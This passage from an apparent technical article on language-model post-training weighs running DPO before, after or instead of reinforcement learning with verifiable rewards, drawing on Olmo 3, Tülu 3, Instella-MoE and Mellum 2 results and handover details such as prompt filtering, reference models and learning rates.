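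Meta published no figures for this effect and didn't separate DPO's influence from SFT's. Most of the changes it describes concern the SFT data. Olmo 3's results suggest the opposite, but they come from a 7B model and preference pairs designed for reasoning. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, and Meta may have had a different kind of preference data in mind. Whether DPO restricts later learning probably depends on which answers it makes less likely.

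### DPO last: a final correction of style

The AlpacaEval scores in the table are the best argument for running DPO last, so that no later stage can undo its effect on style. DPO raised the score of every model, but the later stages lowered it for four of the five. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B lost 9.9 of the 27.5 points it had gained, and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B lost its whole gain.

Meta trained Maverick with a light DPO stage after reinforcement learning. This stage dealt with "corner cases related to model response quality" and helped balance intelligence with conversational ability. Meta's announcement doesn't give the number of preference pairs or the scores before and after the stage, so its benefit is hard to judge.

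Running DPO last could undo some of what reinforcement learning achieved. In the same table, DPO usually lowered IFEval scores, and there would be no later stage to raise them again. A short run with a low learning rate limits the damage but also limits how much the style can change. The pairs could also include maths problems and precise instructions, with the correct answer as the chosen one, so that training doesn't reward style at the expense of accuracy.

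Developers can also protect style during reinforcement learning by training on a mix of tasks. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7B Think SFT model only on precise instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Adding other tasks, including chat graded by a language model, kept the AlpacaEval score high without lowering the IFEval score. The final 7B Think model, trained on such a mix, was the only one in the table whose AlpacaEval score rose after DPO. The other Olmo models also trained on chat, so a mixed dataset doesn't always prevent the loss.

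Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with mathematics when training Instella-MoE, and solved it by using the DPO checkpoint as a teacher. They first trained the DPO model with reinforcement learning on instruction following alone, since it was already strong in mathematics and reasoning. This produced an expert that followed instructions much better but did worse on mathematics. They then retrained the DPO checkpoint with two frozen teachers. As the model answered a mixture of prompts, the expert scored its answers to instruction-following prompts, and a frozen copy of the DPO checkpoint scored the rest.

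Each token in an answer gets the score

log(probability under the teacher) − log(probability under the model in training)

If the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. On prompts that go to the DPO teacher, the two models are identical at first, so every score is about zero. When the model later drifts away from the teacher, the scores pull it back.

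| Instella-MoE checkpoint | IFEval | AIME 2025 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.1 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on instructions | 84.1 | 65.2 | 74.0 |
| After training with both teachers | 83.7 | 73.4 | 75.7 |

The second run kept nearly all of the improvement in instruction following and recovered the lost maths score. A developer can therefore run DPO first and keep its results through later training, but this requires two runs that generate answers instead of one.

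### No DPO: when a program can check the answers

Mellum 2's developers went straight from SFT to RLVR because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data has an answer that a program can check. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report*, this meant they didn't have to train a reward model, whose noise could dominate the gradient. Tülu 3's developers had seen such noise when they added a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward and got worse results than with the verifiable reward alone.

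This is a good reason to prefer RLVR to RLHF, but it doesn't count against DPO, which has no separate reward model either. A better argument for leaving DPO out is that RLVR already learns from contrasts between answers. If the model writes one right and one wrong answer to a maths problem, the update raises the probability of the right one and lowers that of the wrong one, as a DPO update on the same pair would. One difference is that DPO's updates shrink as the margin between the two answers grows.

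*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* cites a study showing that, with two answers per prompt, a common reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is equivalent to online DPO, which was used to train Ministral 3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can therefore do much of what DPO does, with pairs that never become outdated.

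A separate DPO stage is still useful if its pairs contain something that RLVR can't provide, such as a preference about tone or brevity, which a program can't easily check. RLVR also gets no signal from a problem that the model never solves by itself, but a DPO pair can include a correct solution from a stronger model. The Olmo experiment suggests that this kind of information can help even in mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers.

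Whether to skip DPO therefore depends partly on what the model is for. A maths or coding model that users judge mainly by correct results may lose little without DPO. For a general assistant, checkable tasks are only part of its work, and training on them alone can weaken the rest. AlpacaEval scores, for example, fell after training only on instructions.

### What changes in the handover

The DPO checkpoint with the highest scores isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one with a slightly lower score but better answers in informal tests. They then chose between the resulting models by scores, answer length and further informal tests. Tülu 3's developers also tried two DPO checkpoints for their 8B model.

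For Olmo 3 Instruct, limiting the length difference between the two answers in each DPO preference pair improved results only after reinforcement learning. The developers suspect that this is because the 7B model could use at most 8,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning, and a concise model can do more within that limit. The checkpoint trained without limiting the length difference started reinforcement learning with higher scores, but it showed signs of instability or decline earlier than the concise one.

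The developer also has to decide which checkpoint to use for filtering the RLVR prompts. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, the developers sampled eight answers to each prompt from the checkpoint about to enter reinforcement learning, using the same sampling settings as in training. They removed prompts with six or more right answers (a success rate above 62.5 percent). The model solves more of the prompts after DPO, so filtering with the SFT checkpoint would leave in some that have become too easy.

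With only eight answers, this filter makes mistakes. It would remove about 14 percent of prompts with a true success rate of 50 percent and keep about 20 percent of those with a true success rate of 80 percent.

In the 7B experiment, the SFT model did about as well on prompts filtered by the DPO model as on prompts it had filtered itself, so the filter probably doesn't explain why running DPO first worked better. For the 32B model, the developers saved compute by starting from the prompts that the 7B DPO model had filtered. During training, they replaced any prompt whose answers all got the same reward. For the Instruct models, they used easier maths and code problems and skipped the filter.

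The reference model changes too. During DPO, it is normally the SFT checkpoint. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage also penalized moving away from a reference, but used the DPO checkpoint as that reference. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE had no such penalty, so they needed no reference model during reinforcement learning.

The learning rate needs to be tuned again when training moves from DPO to reinforcement learning. It rose from 8e-8 to 1e-6 for Instella-MoE but fell from 5e-7 to 3e-7 for Tülu 3 8B.

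Reinforcement learning also uses a second program to generate the answers, and this program may calculate slightly different probabilities from the training program. Olmo 3's training code corrects for the difference by multiplying each token's contribution to the loss by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's, up to a maximum. If those probabilities are 0.45 and 0.50, the multiplier is 0.9. In a mixture-of-experts model, the two programs may also send the same token to different experts. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded which experts processed each token during generation and used the same ones during training.

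If DPO comes after reinforcement learning, the reference should normally be the checkpoint that reinforcement learning produced. Using the old SFT checkpoint would penalize the policy for changes that reinforcement learning was meant to make. Any stored reference log-probabilities need recomputing, and pairs written by the SFT checkpoint are no longer on-policy. The DPO length limit may also need raising, because a model trained to reason at length can write answers that the earlier limit would cut off.
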